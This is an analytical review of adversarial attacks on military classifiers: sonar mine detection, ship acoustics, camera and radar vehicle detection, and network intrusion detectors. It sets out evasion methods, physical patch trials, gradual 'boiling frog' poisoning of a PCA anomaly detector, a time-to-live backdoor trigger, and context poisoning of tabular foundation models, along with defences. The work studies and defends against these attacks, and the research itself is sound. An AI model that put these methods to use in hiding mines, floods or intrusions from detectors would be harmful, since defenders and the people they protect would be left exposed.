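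The Lambertian formula is also doubtful as a guarantee of physical realism. An attacker who can choose the reflectivity of each point separately can draw almost any pattern on the parts of the seabed that return sound. If the attacker also changes each angle separately, the angles may not fit together into any possible surface. And one brightness value doesn't determine three quantities, since a reflectivity of 0.8 with a cosine of 0.5 gives the same brightness as a reflectivity of 0.5 with a cosine of 0.8. Lei and colleagues built a network to separate the three, but its mean error in seabed height was still 0.32 metres, which is large for an object half a metre high. So LASA's images may follow the statistics of sonar brightness better than ordinary attacked images do, but they don't specify a change that someone could make to the seabed.

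### Random noise

Sonar images also change for reasons unrelated to an attacker. One is a new seabed, which Moore and colleagues tested by leaving out one location at a time. Another is reverberation, the sound that the water and seabed scatter back to the sonar. It gives images a grainy texture called speckle.

In *Training with Noise Adversarial Network* (2020), Ma, Jiang and colleagues tried to make a detector less sensitive to speckle. Reverberation is the sum of many small echoes with random phases, so its amplitude follows a known statistical pattern, the Rayleigh distribution. The researchers attached a small network to the detector to predict how strong the noise should be for each region of an image. During training, they added noise of that strength to the detector's internal features. They also added some noise at an earlier layer, and removed both sources of noise before testing.

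The dataset had 216 images of shipwrecks, aircraft wreckage and human bodies from photo-sharing websites. Random cropping turned these into 5,400 samples, but the 1,200 test samples came from only 48 original images. The improved detector's mean average precision, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and classes, was 90.6%, compared with 81.7% for the original detector. Adding noise directly to the training images raised the original score only to 83.5%. With the heaviest simulated speckle, the improved detector still scored 87.3%, while the original fell to 29.2%.

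Despite the word "adversarial" in its name, this method involves no attacker. The extra network supplied useful training noise, and Ma and colleagues did not train it to fool the detector. They tested speckle and several other kinds of random noise, but no noise chosen to cause a miss. *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition* (2024) also uses the word for a training method, which makes ship recognition less sensitive to distance, water depth and wind.

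### Missing lines and the worst case

Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024), in *ROSAR*, tested both natural noise and deliberate changes on the same detector, a small network for detecting walls, not mines, in a Portuguese harbour. It was meant to run on board an underwater vehicle. They collected three test sets, the first from the same mission as the training data. They recorded the second with the vehicle on the surface in windy weather, and the third in a storm, when the sonar kept coming out of the water, which left black lines across the image.

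They then defined two safety properties, each of which requires the detector to keep finding an object, with the correct label, under a certain kind of change. If *x* is the original brightness of a pixel and *x*′ the altered one, the permitted changes are:

- Pixel noise: (1 − *ε*)*x* ≤ *x*′ ≤ (1 + *ε*)*x* for every pixel.
- Dark lines: *εx* ≤ *x*′ ≤ *x* for every pixel in some randomly chosen rows, with the rest of the image unchanged.

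A larger *ε* permits more change for pixel noise but less for dark lines, where *ε* is the share of the brightness that must remain.

Proving that such a property holds for a whole detector takes too much computing power, so Aubard and colleagues looked for counterexamples, images that stay within the limits but make the detector fail. They ran projected gradient descent for up to two minutes at a given *ε*. If it found a counterexample, they tried a smaller *ε*, and if not, a larger one. After five rounds, they had an approximate limit for each object. The true limits may be tighter, because a two-minute search can miss counterexamples.

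The median limit for dark lines was 0.954. For a typical object, dimming the chosen rows by about 5% was therefore enough to fool the detector when an algorithm chose how much to dim each pixel. In the storm images, whole lines were black, and the same detector still found 74% of the objects. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the images and the number of lines differed. The search also targeted only the detector's most confident candidate for each object, so another candidate might still have led to a detection. Even so, the gap is large enough that tests with natural noise are a poor substitute for tests with an attacker.

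The searches produced 1,017 counterexamples for pixel noise and 1,462 for dark lines, and Aubard and colleagues retrained the detector on each set separately. They also tried 151 images with adversarial patches, which are small patterns that they had optimised against a different detector and pasted over the objects. Retraining on the matching counterexamples raised the median limit for pixel noise from 0.73% to 1.37% and the permitted dimming for dark lines from 4.6% to 6.4%. The dimming increase of 1.85 percentage points matches the improvement of "up to 1.85%" that they report.

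Retraining also changed the detector's performance on the three ordinary test sets. The table gives the share of objects found, followed by the number of false alarms.

| Test images | Original | Retrained on pixel noise | Retrained on dark lines | Retrained on patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mission as training | 82%, 76 | 54%, 15 | 53%, 24 | 39%, 4 |
| On the surface, windy | 59%, 28 | 37%, 0 | 36%, 0 | 30%, 0 |
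| Storm | 74%, 143 | 53%, 32 | 56%, 46 | 42%, 18 |

Aubard and colleagues consider the retrained detectors more reliable because they raise fewer false alarms. But all three also missed far more objects, including in the storm images that the dark-lines property was meant to represent, which would usually be a bad trade-off for mine hunting. Lowering the alert threshold might recover many of the lost detections, because average precision, which covers all thresholds, stayed about the same or improved slightly. However, the safety properties also depend on that threshold, so the limits would have to be measured again.

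The gain in robustness may also be partly due to how it was measured. The search started from the objects the detector had found in the unaltered image. If a retrained detector finds only the easier objects, the hard ones drop out of the calculation, and the median limit can rise even if no object has become harder to hide. A fairer comparison would use the same objects before and after retraining and count any object missed in the unaltered image as a failure.

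### Attacks on the sound of ships

*Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (2023) studies passive listening, in which a receiver picks up the sound that ships make. A mine on the seabed makes no such sound, so the results apply to mine imaging only as another example of how fragile deep learning models can be.

The researchers, at China's National University of Defense Technology, trained four networks to recognise types of ship from spectrograms of their sound, using two sets of real recordings. With full access to the networks, they added small, deliberate changes to the spectrograms. Under the strongest perturbation in the main tests, accuracy fell from over 90% to under 25% on the first dataset and from about 78% to under 20% on the second. The researchers put the typical drop under the iterative attack at about 70%. On the first dataset,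 the changes had roughly 0.3% to 4% of the original signal's power.

The starting accuracy may be too high because the researchers cut the recordings into five-second segments before dividing them into training and test data, so segments of the same recording could end up in both. They also counted any wrong label as a success for the attack. Many of the errors on the second dataset were tankers labelled as cargo ships, which would matter much less to a navy than a submarine labelled as a fishing boat.

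The attack changed the spectrogram directly, so nobody had to produce a sound with the same effect. The Naval Postgraduate School's submarine simulation went further by calculating a signal that a loudspeaker could emit. None of the four attack papers in the 2024 survey includes a comparable calculation for a mine-hunting sonar.

### What editing an image leaves out

LASA and the ROSAR counterexamples alter an image after the sonar has recorded it, which someone laying a mine can't do. Neither experiment tested whether the same pixel changes would still work on a second pass, with a different range, angle and speckle.

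An intruder who broke into the computers that store the survey recordings could edit the images. But the same intruder could also replace the contact with a copy of the bare seabed next to it, which requires no knowledge of the classifier and would probably fool a human reviewer too. Subtle pixel changes would mainly help an intruder who expected somebody to compare the edited recording with another copy, and even a simple file checksum would reveal the changes.

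## Physical trials and what they imply for mines

Nobody seems to have published a trial in which researchers altered a real object, placed it on the seabed and checked whether a mine classifier missed it. The attack papers in the 2024 survey by Aubard and colleagues all work on recorded sonar data. Any navy that has run such a trial would have good reason not to publish it.

The most closely related public evidence concerns vehicles, ships and landmines imaged by cameras or radar. Most of it comes from simulation, even in papers that use the word "physical".

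### Concealment and adversarial alteration

*Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues, 2020) divides traditional naval camouflage into two kinds. Concealment reduces a ship's signature so that it blends into the background. Disruptive camouflage leaves the ship visible but makes its size, speed, heading or class hard to judge. Navies experimented with disruptive camouflage in both world wars by painting ships in bold "dazzle" patterns.

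Concealment weakens the signal that reaches every observer, whether a neural network, an older program or a human operator. An adversarial alteration exploits errors in one trained model, or similar errors in several, so it may leave the signal as strong as before or even strengthen it. A person looking at the same image may see the object plainly.

Retraining or replacing the model may defeat an adversarial alteration, but no model can recover an echo that never reached the sonar. An attacker must also know or guess something about the model to fool it, but can conceal an object without that knowledge.

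A trial that reports only that a detector missed an altered object can't show whether the optimised pattern caused the miss or any similar pattern would have done the same. Researchers can find out by adding a control, such as a random pattern of the same size and strength. If the detector misses the object just as often with the random pattern, the optimisation made no difference.

### Printed patterns seen from the air

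The best physical evidence comes from vehicles filmed from above. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues drove a jeep around a remote site while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), as they describe in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US research institute RAND. They attached printed patterns to the jeep and laid some along its route. They designed the patterns with full knowledge of the three detectors under attack.

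Pasting the patterns into images digitally cut detection rates to nearly zero. Outdoors, the effect depended heavily on the drone's height. Above about 100 feet (30 metres), the patterns stopped working because the camera could no longer capture them clearly.

Even at lower heights, the patterns did not really hide the jeep. In the report's illustrated examples, the detectors marked it as two objects instead of one, so anyone who checked the alerts would still look in the right place. A mine layer would gain little from making one mine show up as two contacts.

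The detectors were also poorly suited to the scene. None of them had a category for jeeps, two were not designed for desert conditions, and one often labelled the unaltered jeep a building. Zhang and colleagues describe the physical effect but give no success rate, so their trial shows that much of the digital effect disappeared but not how much.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) gives figures for both settings. The attacker also had full knowledge of the detector. One printed pattern covered much of a car's roof, and another consisted of strips on the ground around the car. Cameras recorded the cars from about 40 metres above a side street and from a drone about 60 metres above a car park. However, the heading of the physical results table cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the physical figures may come from that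 earlier trial.

The table shows how much of the detector's original confidence remained on the side street. The digital and physical figures use slightly different averages, so small differences between them mean little.

| Position of the pattern | Confidence left, digital test | Confidence left, physical test |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 27% | 20% to 34% |
| On the ground around the car | 14% | 43% to 75% |

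The roof pattern lost almost none of its effect outdoors, while the ground pattern, which had been the better attack, became the worse one. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disrupt the ground pattern because it depends on its exact position relative to the car. The roof pattern moves with the car. It was less reliable in the car park, though, where 21% to 75% of the confidence remained.

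These figures don't show how often the detector missed a car. A detector whose confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.25 still raises an alert if the threshold is 0.2. Woo and Lee report detection results only for the digital test, measured as mean average precision.

Woo and Lee included a random roof pattern as a control. The detector's mean average precision was 56.2% with no pattern, 20.0% with the random pattern and 6.0% with the optimised one, so about 70% of the drop came from covering the roof with something unfamiliar. They attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns, and their confidence figures support this, because the random pattern reduced confidence by only 29%, compared with 73% for the optimised one. But mean average precision is closer to what matters to somebody who relies on the detections, and by that measure the optimisation added much less.

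The two measures also lead to opposite conclusions about designing patterns for varied weather. Woo and Lee designed some of the patterns using images with simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light. These patterns reduced confidence less than the others did, so Woo and Lee conclude that the simulated conditions did not help the attacker. But the same patterns reduced mean average precision more. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether designing for variety would help a mine layer, who would have to prepare for conditions they cannot predict.

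### Radar reflections, so far only in simulation

Radar resembles sonar more than a camera does. Synthetic aperture radar sends out pulses and builds an image from the echoes, with bright spots and shadows much like those in a sonar image. An attacker has to change how an object reflects the pulse, so changing its colour is not enough.

Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, calculated how to attach reflecting objects, called scatterers, to a vehicle so that a radar classifier mislabels it. Seven numbers describe each scatterer, including its position, length, orientation and strength. If *s* is the set of scatterers and *I*(*s*) is their simulated radar image, the attack looks for the *s* that will

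maximise *J*(*θ*, *x* + *I*(*s*), *y*) + *λ* · (average position score)

The first term is the classifier's loss, in the same notation as before. The position score is highest for scatterers on the vehicle, and *λ* sets its weight.

The position score is meant to rule out solutions that would not work in practice. An earlier attack without it tended to place scatterers in the vehicle's shadow, where they had a large effect on the classifier. But little of the radar pulse reaches the shadow, so a real scatterer there would hardly show up in the image. The shadow also moves when the radar images the vehicle from another direction.

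Ye and colleagues tested the attack on 100 radar images that all nine of their classifiers had labelled correctly, giving the attacker full knowledge of each classifier. The success rate ranged from 50% to 89% across classifiers with one scatterer, and from 77% to 100% with three.

The researchers added simulated reflections to an existing image instead of building scatterers. This method leaves out any echoes that would bounce between a scatterer and the vehicle. They also considered only fixed viewing directions and calculated a new set of scatterers for each image. The classifier could choose only among ten types of ground vehicle, so every successful attack made it mistake one vehicle for another. It had no label for an empty scene, so the experiment didn't test whether the attack could hide a vehicle.

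*SAR-PATT* (2024) reports a "physical" success rate of up to 97.87%, measured in a radar simulator. The attack first changes the simulated radar data, then works out which changes to the surface of a three-dimensional computer model would produce similar data. The simulator makes a new radar image from the altered model. Before this last step, the success rate was up to 99.02%, about one percentage point higher. Both rates come from simulation, so the small drop is very weak evidence of how well the attack would work outdoors.

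The paper's result on transferability is more useful. Attacks designed against one network fooled five others 77.5% of the time on average, although the attacker had no access to those five. The paper also reports that the attack worked from different directions in the simulator. But like the Lambertian attack on sonar images, it may require a surface that nobody can make.

*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) reports that an attenuation-based patch greatly reduces mean average precision. It says the method has "potential for physical realization", which is a weaker claim than saying it was physically tested.

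In the RAND report, Zhang and colleagues tried a much simpler attack. They added a bright simulated reflection to the centre of each vehicle in a set of radar images, without optimising it against the detector. Mean average precision fell from 57% to 32%, but stayed at 57% when they placed the reflections at random in the scene. After they retrained the detector on images with reflections on the vehicles, mean average precision recovered to 56%.

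The recovery is encouraging for defenders, but they can train against the trick only after they notice it. Zhang and colleagues argue that this trick would be easy to notice and is a poor way to hide something, because a bright spot in a radar image suggests something man-made and may lead the defender to send another sensor.

### Ships, infrared video and landmines

Løkken and colleagues, at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, tried to make frigates look civilian to neural networks. They trained seven classifiers on photographs from a website for ship enthusiasts. Some distinguished military from civilian ships, and others distinguished frigates from cruise ships. Another network then generated patterns, which the researchers overlaid on part of each frigate in the photographs. They made the patterns slightly transparent and blurred their edges to imitate paint, but did not paint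 them on a real ship.

The physical trials had good controls. Checkerboard patterns and pieces of cruise ship photographs, put in the same places as the generated patterns, did not fool any of the classifiers, so any effect of the generated patterns came from their design.

The results depended strongly on what the attacker knew. One pattern fooled the classifier it was designed against in five of six test photographs, but it never fooled the three classifiers trained on the broader set of ships. A pattern designed against one of those broader classifiers fooled a frigate classifier with the same architecture in one photograph out of six. Løkken and colleagues call these results "somewhat inconclusive", which seems right with only six photographs.

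They also designed a pattern against four classifiers at once, aiming only to make them less confident. Each of the four then labelled at least two of the six frigates as civilian. Designing patterns this way might help attacks transfer to other classifiers, but they tested the pattern only on the same four. They had found in earlier work that such patterns coped better with added noise than with a loss of contrast or resolution. The sensitivity to resolution would probably be a problem for a similar attack on sonar, where an object often covers few pixels.

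Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf studied military vehicles for the Dutch research organisation TNO in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024). They calculated a single faint pattern that an attacker could lay over every frame of a video. The attack needs full knowledge of the detector and access to the camera or its output, so it is digital rather than a physical trial.

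The researchers designed the pattern using infrared video of vehicles at 1,500 metres, but it also worked on other vehicles and at other distances. It reduced mean average precision at seven other distances by 89% on average. The abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95%, but the paper's figures for each distance have a median of 90%. A shuffled version of the pattern reduced the score by 16% and random noise by 1%, so almost all of the effect was adversarial.

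The attack was much less effective on a different sensor. A pattern designed for daytime infrared reduced the score by 39% on infrared video taken at night and by 29% on ordinary video. A pattern designed for ordinary video reduced the score by only 7% and 2% on the two infrared sets. Each sensor had its own trained detector, so these tests changed the model as well as the image. The combined effect is still informative, because a navy that changed its sonar would probably retrain its classifier too.

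*Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues, 2025) has the subject closest to mines but the thinnest evidence. The researchers trained a classifier on simulated images of landmines, grenades, projectiles and rockets. They then used the classifier's gradient to change the pixels of one image of a grenade. One method made the classifier label it a landmine, and another made it label it a projectile. Either label would still warn a deminer of an explosive. The classifier had no harmless category, so this attack could not have produced a targeted false negative.

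Lekhak and colleagues were mainly interested in whether the classifier's uncertainty could reveal an attack. They ran each image through the classifier 100 times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measured how much the answers varied. The unaltered grenade scored 0.22. The multi-step attack raised this to between 2.5 and 5.6, but the one-step attack raised it only to between 0.28 and 0.56. One noisy image that the classifier labelled correctly scored 0.84, so a threshold low enough to catch the one-step attack would also have flagged that image.

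The table sets out which results come from physical tests. "Full" means that the attacker knew everything about the model.

| Study | How the researchers tested it | Attacker's knowledge | Loss between digital and physical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, jeep | Physical, printed patterns | Full | Nearly total digital effect, none above about 30 metres |
| Woo and Lee, cars | Physical, possibly an earlier trial | Full | Small for roof patterns on the street, large for ground patterns |
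| Zhang and colleagues, radar | Simulated | Not needed for the main test | Not measured |
| Ye and colleagues, radar | Simulated | Full | Not measured |
| *SAR-PATT*, radar | Simulated | Full, with a transfer test on five other networks | Not measured |
| Løkken and colleagues, frigates | Simulated on photographs | Full, partial and none | Not measured |
| van Lier and colleagues, vehicles | Digital overlay on video | Full | Not measured |
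| Lekhak and colleagues, landmines | Digital changes to a simulated image | Full | Not measured |

### Is it too hard to do in a war?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They assume that the attacker has to change something in the physical world, because an intruder who had already broken into the defender's network could do worse things than fool a classifier. They give several reasons why physical attacks would be difficult.

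One argument is that the attacker needs to know a lot about the model. The paper's own experiment gives this only limited support. It tested attackers with different amounts of knowledge against a network that recognised small photographs with 73% accuracy. An attacker with full knowledge reduced accuracy to 8%, and one who knew neither the training data nor the network's design still reduced it to 18%. When the second attacker's training images were also blurred, as if they came from a different sensor, accuracy was 20%. Lack of knowledge therefore weakened the attack only slightly in this test, although collecting and labelling substitute data for a military sensor would take far more work than for everyday photographs.

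The argument from distance is stronger, because a pattern has to be large enough for the sensor to see it clearly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that against distant aircraft it might have to be at least as big as a football field, which would be practical only for targets that rarely move.

An attacker also has to keep fooling the detector over time. If a pattern worked in 99% of video frames, a detector processing 30 frames a second would still detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, which is often enough to track it. This calculation assumes that frames are independent, but consecutive frames are very similar, so the real gaps could be longer.

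Zhang and colleagues also argue that simpler methods often work better. In their test on a system that identifies speakers by their voices, an adversarial attack reduced accuracy from 82% to 70%, while static reduced it to 56% and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The adversarial attack had been designed to fool software that transcribes speech, so the comparison was not fair. But they still seem right that an attacker who wants to avoid detection has no reason to prefer a sophisticated method when an ordinary one works.

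The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) also thinks that laboratory results are a poor guide to war, but it concludes that the risks to military systems "remain largely unknown". *SABER*, the page for its programme on Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, gives this assessment because nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) adds that most demonstrations took place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model.

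SABER is meant to close this gap by building a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to test them. Its manager is Nathaniel Bastian, who co-wrote some of the network studies described earlier. DARPA reports that he is concerned with how an adversary might combine different kinds of attack, which single-method experiments cannot show.

The plans address several weaknesses of the existing studies. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will receive different amounts of information about the target so that DARPA can see how much access matters. The team will also have to consider several sensors at once, including cameras and laser scanners on a ground vehicle, and ordinary and thermal cameras on a drone.

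DARPA does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, describes a four-month planning stage followed by nine months with four exercises, including repeated tests on uncrewed ground vehicles. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that BAE Systems had a $3.9 million contract (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the planning stage began around the time of the BAE announcement, the first exercises would run until about March 2027.

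I think DARPA's conclusion fits the evidence better. RAND gives good reasons to expect attacks to weaken outdoors, and its jeep trial supports them. But one jeep at one site and simulated radar images are not enough to show that physical attacks are infeasible in most cases. DARPA's position has a weakness too, because a lack of demonstrations is not evidence either way about whether attacks work. SABER covers ground and air systems, so even good results from it would leave mine hunting largely untested.

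### From vehicles to mines

Several of RAND's arguments are much weaker when the hidden object is a mine. A mine on the seabed doesn't move, and RAND treats stationary targets as the exception for which large patterns might be practical. A sonar also gets far fewer looks than a video camera. If an alteration fooled the classifier on 99% of passes, three independent passes would have only about a 3% chance of revealing the mine. The 99% figure is very generous to the attacker, but RAND's argument from a camera's 30 frames a second clearly doesn't apply.

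The mine layer could also, in principle, examine the object with their own sonar before laying it. This would partly make up for not knowing the defender's classifier, as a surrogate model does for a network intruder. The transfer results are mixed on how well this would work. Attacks often transferred between the radar classifiers in *SAR-PATT*, which all dealt with the same simulated scenes, but rarely between the Norwegian ship classifiers trained on different data. The Norwegian experiment is the closer comparison, because a navy's classifier would presumably have learned from its own archive of sonar images.

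The results of the camera studies cannot be transferred directly to sonar, which works at a very different wavelength and does not record printed colours. The radar studies are closer in wavelength. The radar that RAND simulated has a wavelength of about 2 centimetres, and 100-kilohertz sound in water has one of about 1.5 centimetres. But sound can enter an object and come out again later, while most of a radar echo from a vehicle comes from its surface. A set of scatterers calculated for radar would therefore not show how an object would appear on sonar.

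The method of calculation carries over from one type of sensor to another better than the solutions do. Bassett and colleagues, whose simulated submarine evaded a listening device, point out that replacing the equation for sound with the equations for electromagnetic waves would let researchers attack other sensors the same way. The reverse should also hold, so the radar work gives some reason to think someone could pose the same problem for a mine-hunting sonar, though it doesn't show that the problem has a solution that still works as a mine.

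The viewing angle probably causes attackers more difficulty at sea than in any of these studies. A car's owner knows that its roof will face upwards, and Ye and colleagues knew the direction of the radar, but a mine layer doesn't know how the mine will lie or where the sonar will pass. The pattern on the ground around the car shows that an attack can be less effective when it depends on exact positions. Anyone altering the seabed around a mine would face the same problem, and currents would also move the sediment.

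None of the vehicle or ship studies left its target outdoors for months. Marine growth and sediment gradually change an object's surface and outline. This would probably spoil a finely tuned alteration, much as the loss of contrast weakened the Norwegian patterns, although nobody seems to have measured the effect for sonar. The same processes might make an ordinary mine harder to see, so over time concealment probably works better than adversarial alteration. Growth and sediment matter less in a crisis, when a navy may start hunting for mines within days of their being laid.

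The other large difference is that the researchers in all these studies could check the detector's output and improve their design, which a mine layer can't do. The defender may not know when the detector misses a mine either. Zhang and colleagues estimate that once a defender notices an attack on an AI system, it takes days to weeks to develop a countermeasure and hours to install new software. How long it takes to notice the attack depends partly on luck and on how often people make spot checks.

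The navy can then run its stored sonar recordings through the retrained classifier and re-examine contacts that the old one dismissed. This is useful because the mines are still in place and unchanged. The defender would not have this advantage against RAND's moving vehicles.

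## Attacks on the training data of both detectors

An attacker who can't reach a detector, or even see its output, may still be able to influence the data it learns from. Poisoning that data lets the attacker create a weakness in the model and exploit it later, whereas an evasion attack has to find a weakness that the trained model already has.

### How an attacker could reach the data

Good labelled traffic is scarce, so defenders often use data that somebody else collected. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this by uploading a poisoned dataset to a popular hosting site, imitating a well-known dataset on another site, or infiltrating or bribing a data-labelling company. Traffic captures that organisations share with each other carry the same risk.

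A network detector may also learn from the traffic it monitors. Operators retrain it on recent data because traffic changes over time, and sometimes to catch new kinds of evasion. Anyone who can send traffic through the network can add to the next training set without breaking into any system, although they don't control the labels.

Sonar training data is harder for attackers to reach because navies collect and label much of it themselves. But researchers also use public sonar images, and they often start from neural networks that others have trained on ordinary photographs.

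### Widening what counts as normal

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known study of gradual poisoning. Its target is an anomaly detector for a backbone network, which carries traffic between cities. The attacker wants to send a flood of traffic across the network without triggering an alert, and controls some computers or a router where the flood will enter.

The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which the traffic on all the links usually varies together. It splits each new set of traffic volumes into a part that follows those directions and a remainder, *r*, and raises an alert when

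‖*r*‖² > *Q*

where *Q* is a threshold set from past data. Before the flood, the attacker adds irregular extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route. The route then seems naturally variable, and the next time the operators retrain the detector, one of its normal directions tilts towards that route. More of the later flood follows the normal directions, so *r* is smaller.

In an earlier paper, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), the same group measured the effect on traffic from Abilene, a US research network. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of simulated floods. After one week of chaff that raised traffic along the route by 10% on average, it missed 24%. The attacker needed to know only the current traffic at their own entry point, and added more chaff when that traffic was heavy. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including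 future traffic, could raise the miss rate to 38% with the same amount of chaff, but nobody is likely to know that much.

The "boiling frog" version spreads the chaff over several weeks. Each week, the operators remove any traffic the current detector flags and retrain on the rest. A small amount of chaff passes this filter and makes the next detector slightly more tolerant, which lets the attacker add more the following week. When traffic grew by 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks.

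In the 2009 paper, the researchers tested this version on simulated weeks of traffic because the real recording changed so much from week to week that the detector didn't work consistently even without an attacker. They argue that failing on steady, easy data is strong evidence against the detector, which seems fair. On a real network, ordinary drift would help hide the chaff but also make it harder for the attacker to predict what the next detector will accept.

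As a defence, they replaced the variance in PCA with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the readings from their own median. The readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a standard deviation of about 1.6. If an attacker changes the last one to 100, the standard deviation rises to about 40, but the median absolute deviation stays at 1. The researchers also used medians to set the alert threshold. Poisoning had little effect on the new detector, which did about as well as the old one on clean traffic. Medians stop helping once an attacker controls about half of the readings, so a patient attacker who injected chaff most of the time might still succeed.

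Gradual poisoning also threatens detectors in industrial plants. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes an attacker who wants a false sensor reading, such as a wrong water level, to pass as normal. Only data that raises no alert enters the retraining set, so the attacker must change the data in small steps. The attacker must also know the retraining schedule or keep injecting data until the operators retrain. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) found that regularly retrained autoencoders can be poisoned, but considered them more robust than models in other fields.

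### A backdoor in an intrusion detector

Gradual poisoning makes a detector more tolerant of a whole kind of traffic, and somebody may notice the change. A backdoor affects only items that carry the trigger, so the detector can still pass ordinary tests.

Høyheim and colleagues, from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and the universities of Oslo and Edinburgh, planted backdoors in a NIDS and then tried to remove them. They used about 1.9 million flows from simulated attacks on a small company, of which about 3% were malicious. The detector was a small neural network with 121 features.

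The trigger used time to live, a counter in each packet that every router on the way lowers by one. The sender chooses the starting value, so the counter is easy to manipulate. A flow record keeps the highest and lowest values seen. In the original data, the highest value was always between 62 and 64, and the researchers changed it to 66 in the poisoned flows. In a second experiment, they also set the lowest value to 61.

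The attacker put the trigger in 1% of the flows, divided equally between malicious and benign traffic, and relabelled the malicious ones as benign. If that means half of the triggered flows were malicious, the 1% figure understates the tampering, because the attacker had to mislabel about one in six of all the malicious flows.

The table shows the share of malicious flows that the detector caught.

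| Trigger | Backdoored, trigger absent | Backdoored, trigger present | Repaired, trigger absent | Repaired, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value only | 91.3% | 5.2% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Highest and lowest values | 90.9% | 0.0% | 90.9% | 90.5% |

The attack success rate was therefore at least 94% with the first trigger and 100% with the second. The repair almost completely removed both backdoors. It also slightly raised accuracy on unaltered benign flows, to 99.5% and 99.7%. However, the percentages are consistent with a test on 10,000 flows of which only 231 were malicious, too few to rule out a loss of a few percentage points in ordinary detection.

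To find the backdoor, the researchers used the fact that each unit in this network outputs zero unless its total input is positive. For any one flow, the units at zero drop out, and the remaining connections form "active paths" from the features to the output. Along those paths, the network's score (before its final conversion to a probability) is just a weighted sum, and

contribution of feature *j* = *β*ⱼ · *x*ⱼ

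where *x*ⱼ is the feature's value and *β*ⱼ is the slope of the score for that feature. This is the same gradient that an evasion attacker follows.

They calculated these contributions for flows that the model had classified as benign, then used a clustering algorithm to group flows with similar patterns. With the first trigger, the smaller of two groups contained 3,233 flows, all with a highest value of 66, and only three flows with that value were in the larger group. The time-to-live feature also differed most between the groups, which pointed to the trigger. With the second trigger, 430 of 3,573 triggered flows were in the larger group, so triggers that involve more features may be harder to find.

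For the repair, they found the paths that the smaller group used more than 50 times. They then zeroed the weights connecting the suspicious features to the first layer along those paths. This required no retraining or relabelling.

The results are promising, but the researchers planted the backdoors themselves and tested only one dataset. The method needs data that contains the trigger, so it can't check a downloaded model that comes without its training data. It also can't distinguish a backdoor from an accidental pattern, so an analyst has to judge whether a model's reliance on time to live is suspicious. These triggers were also easy to find, since a simple list of the values in a trusted sample would have shown that 66 never occurs. Real networks have a wider range of values, which would make a trigger harder to spot this way.

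Høyheim and colleagues give several reasons why backdoors matter to armed forces. NATO's AI strategy requires reliable models and promotes AI for cyber defence. A military operations centre must expect an advanced opponent, so it needs high-quality labelled data, and it may have to get some of that data from outside. They add that a military's own sensor data could already contain a trigger, and that somebody might mislabel the affected records as benign during cleaning. Their argument that attackers have an opportunity is sound, but they give no evidence that anyone has used it.

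### Poisoning the examples given to a pretrained model

A tabular foundation model is pretrained on other tables and needs no training on the defender's data. To classify a network flow, the user gives the model that flow and a set of labelled flows, called the context. An attacker who can change the context can therefore change the model's classifications without altering its weights.

Nassiri et al. tested two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on CICIDS2017 and on traffic from internet-connected devices infected by botnets. Each context had 2,000 flows, half of them malicious. The backdoor attack set some features to ten standard deviations above the mean and labelled the altered flows as benign.

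With ten poisoned flows, malicious flows with the trigger passed as benign on CICIDS2017 96% of the time with TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% with TabICL. On the botnet data, the rate was at least 99.7% with both models. With 40 poisoned flows, the rate on CICIDS2017 was 100%. Even when a fifth of the context was poisoned, both models remained at least 99.8% accurate on ordinary flows.

Wrong labels without a trigger did much less damage. With 20% of flows mislabelled, the largest share tested, TabPFN-2.5 still had 98.9% accuracy on CICIDS2017, though TabICL's accuracy fell to 88.2%.

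In the most restricted attack, the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled flows went into the context. The attacker filled up to 20% of the context with flows that closely resembled the opposite class. This caused no systematic loss of accuracy, even on the tenth of the test flows that were hardest to tell apart. A different method of choosing genuine flows might still mislead the models.

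An attacker might do better with other methods, such as leaving out all examples of one type of attack. Detectors that Verkerken and colleagues trained on one version of a password-guessing attack often missed the other version completely, which suggests that missing examples can matter more than confusing ones.

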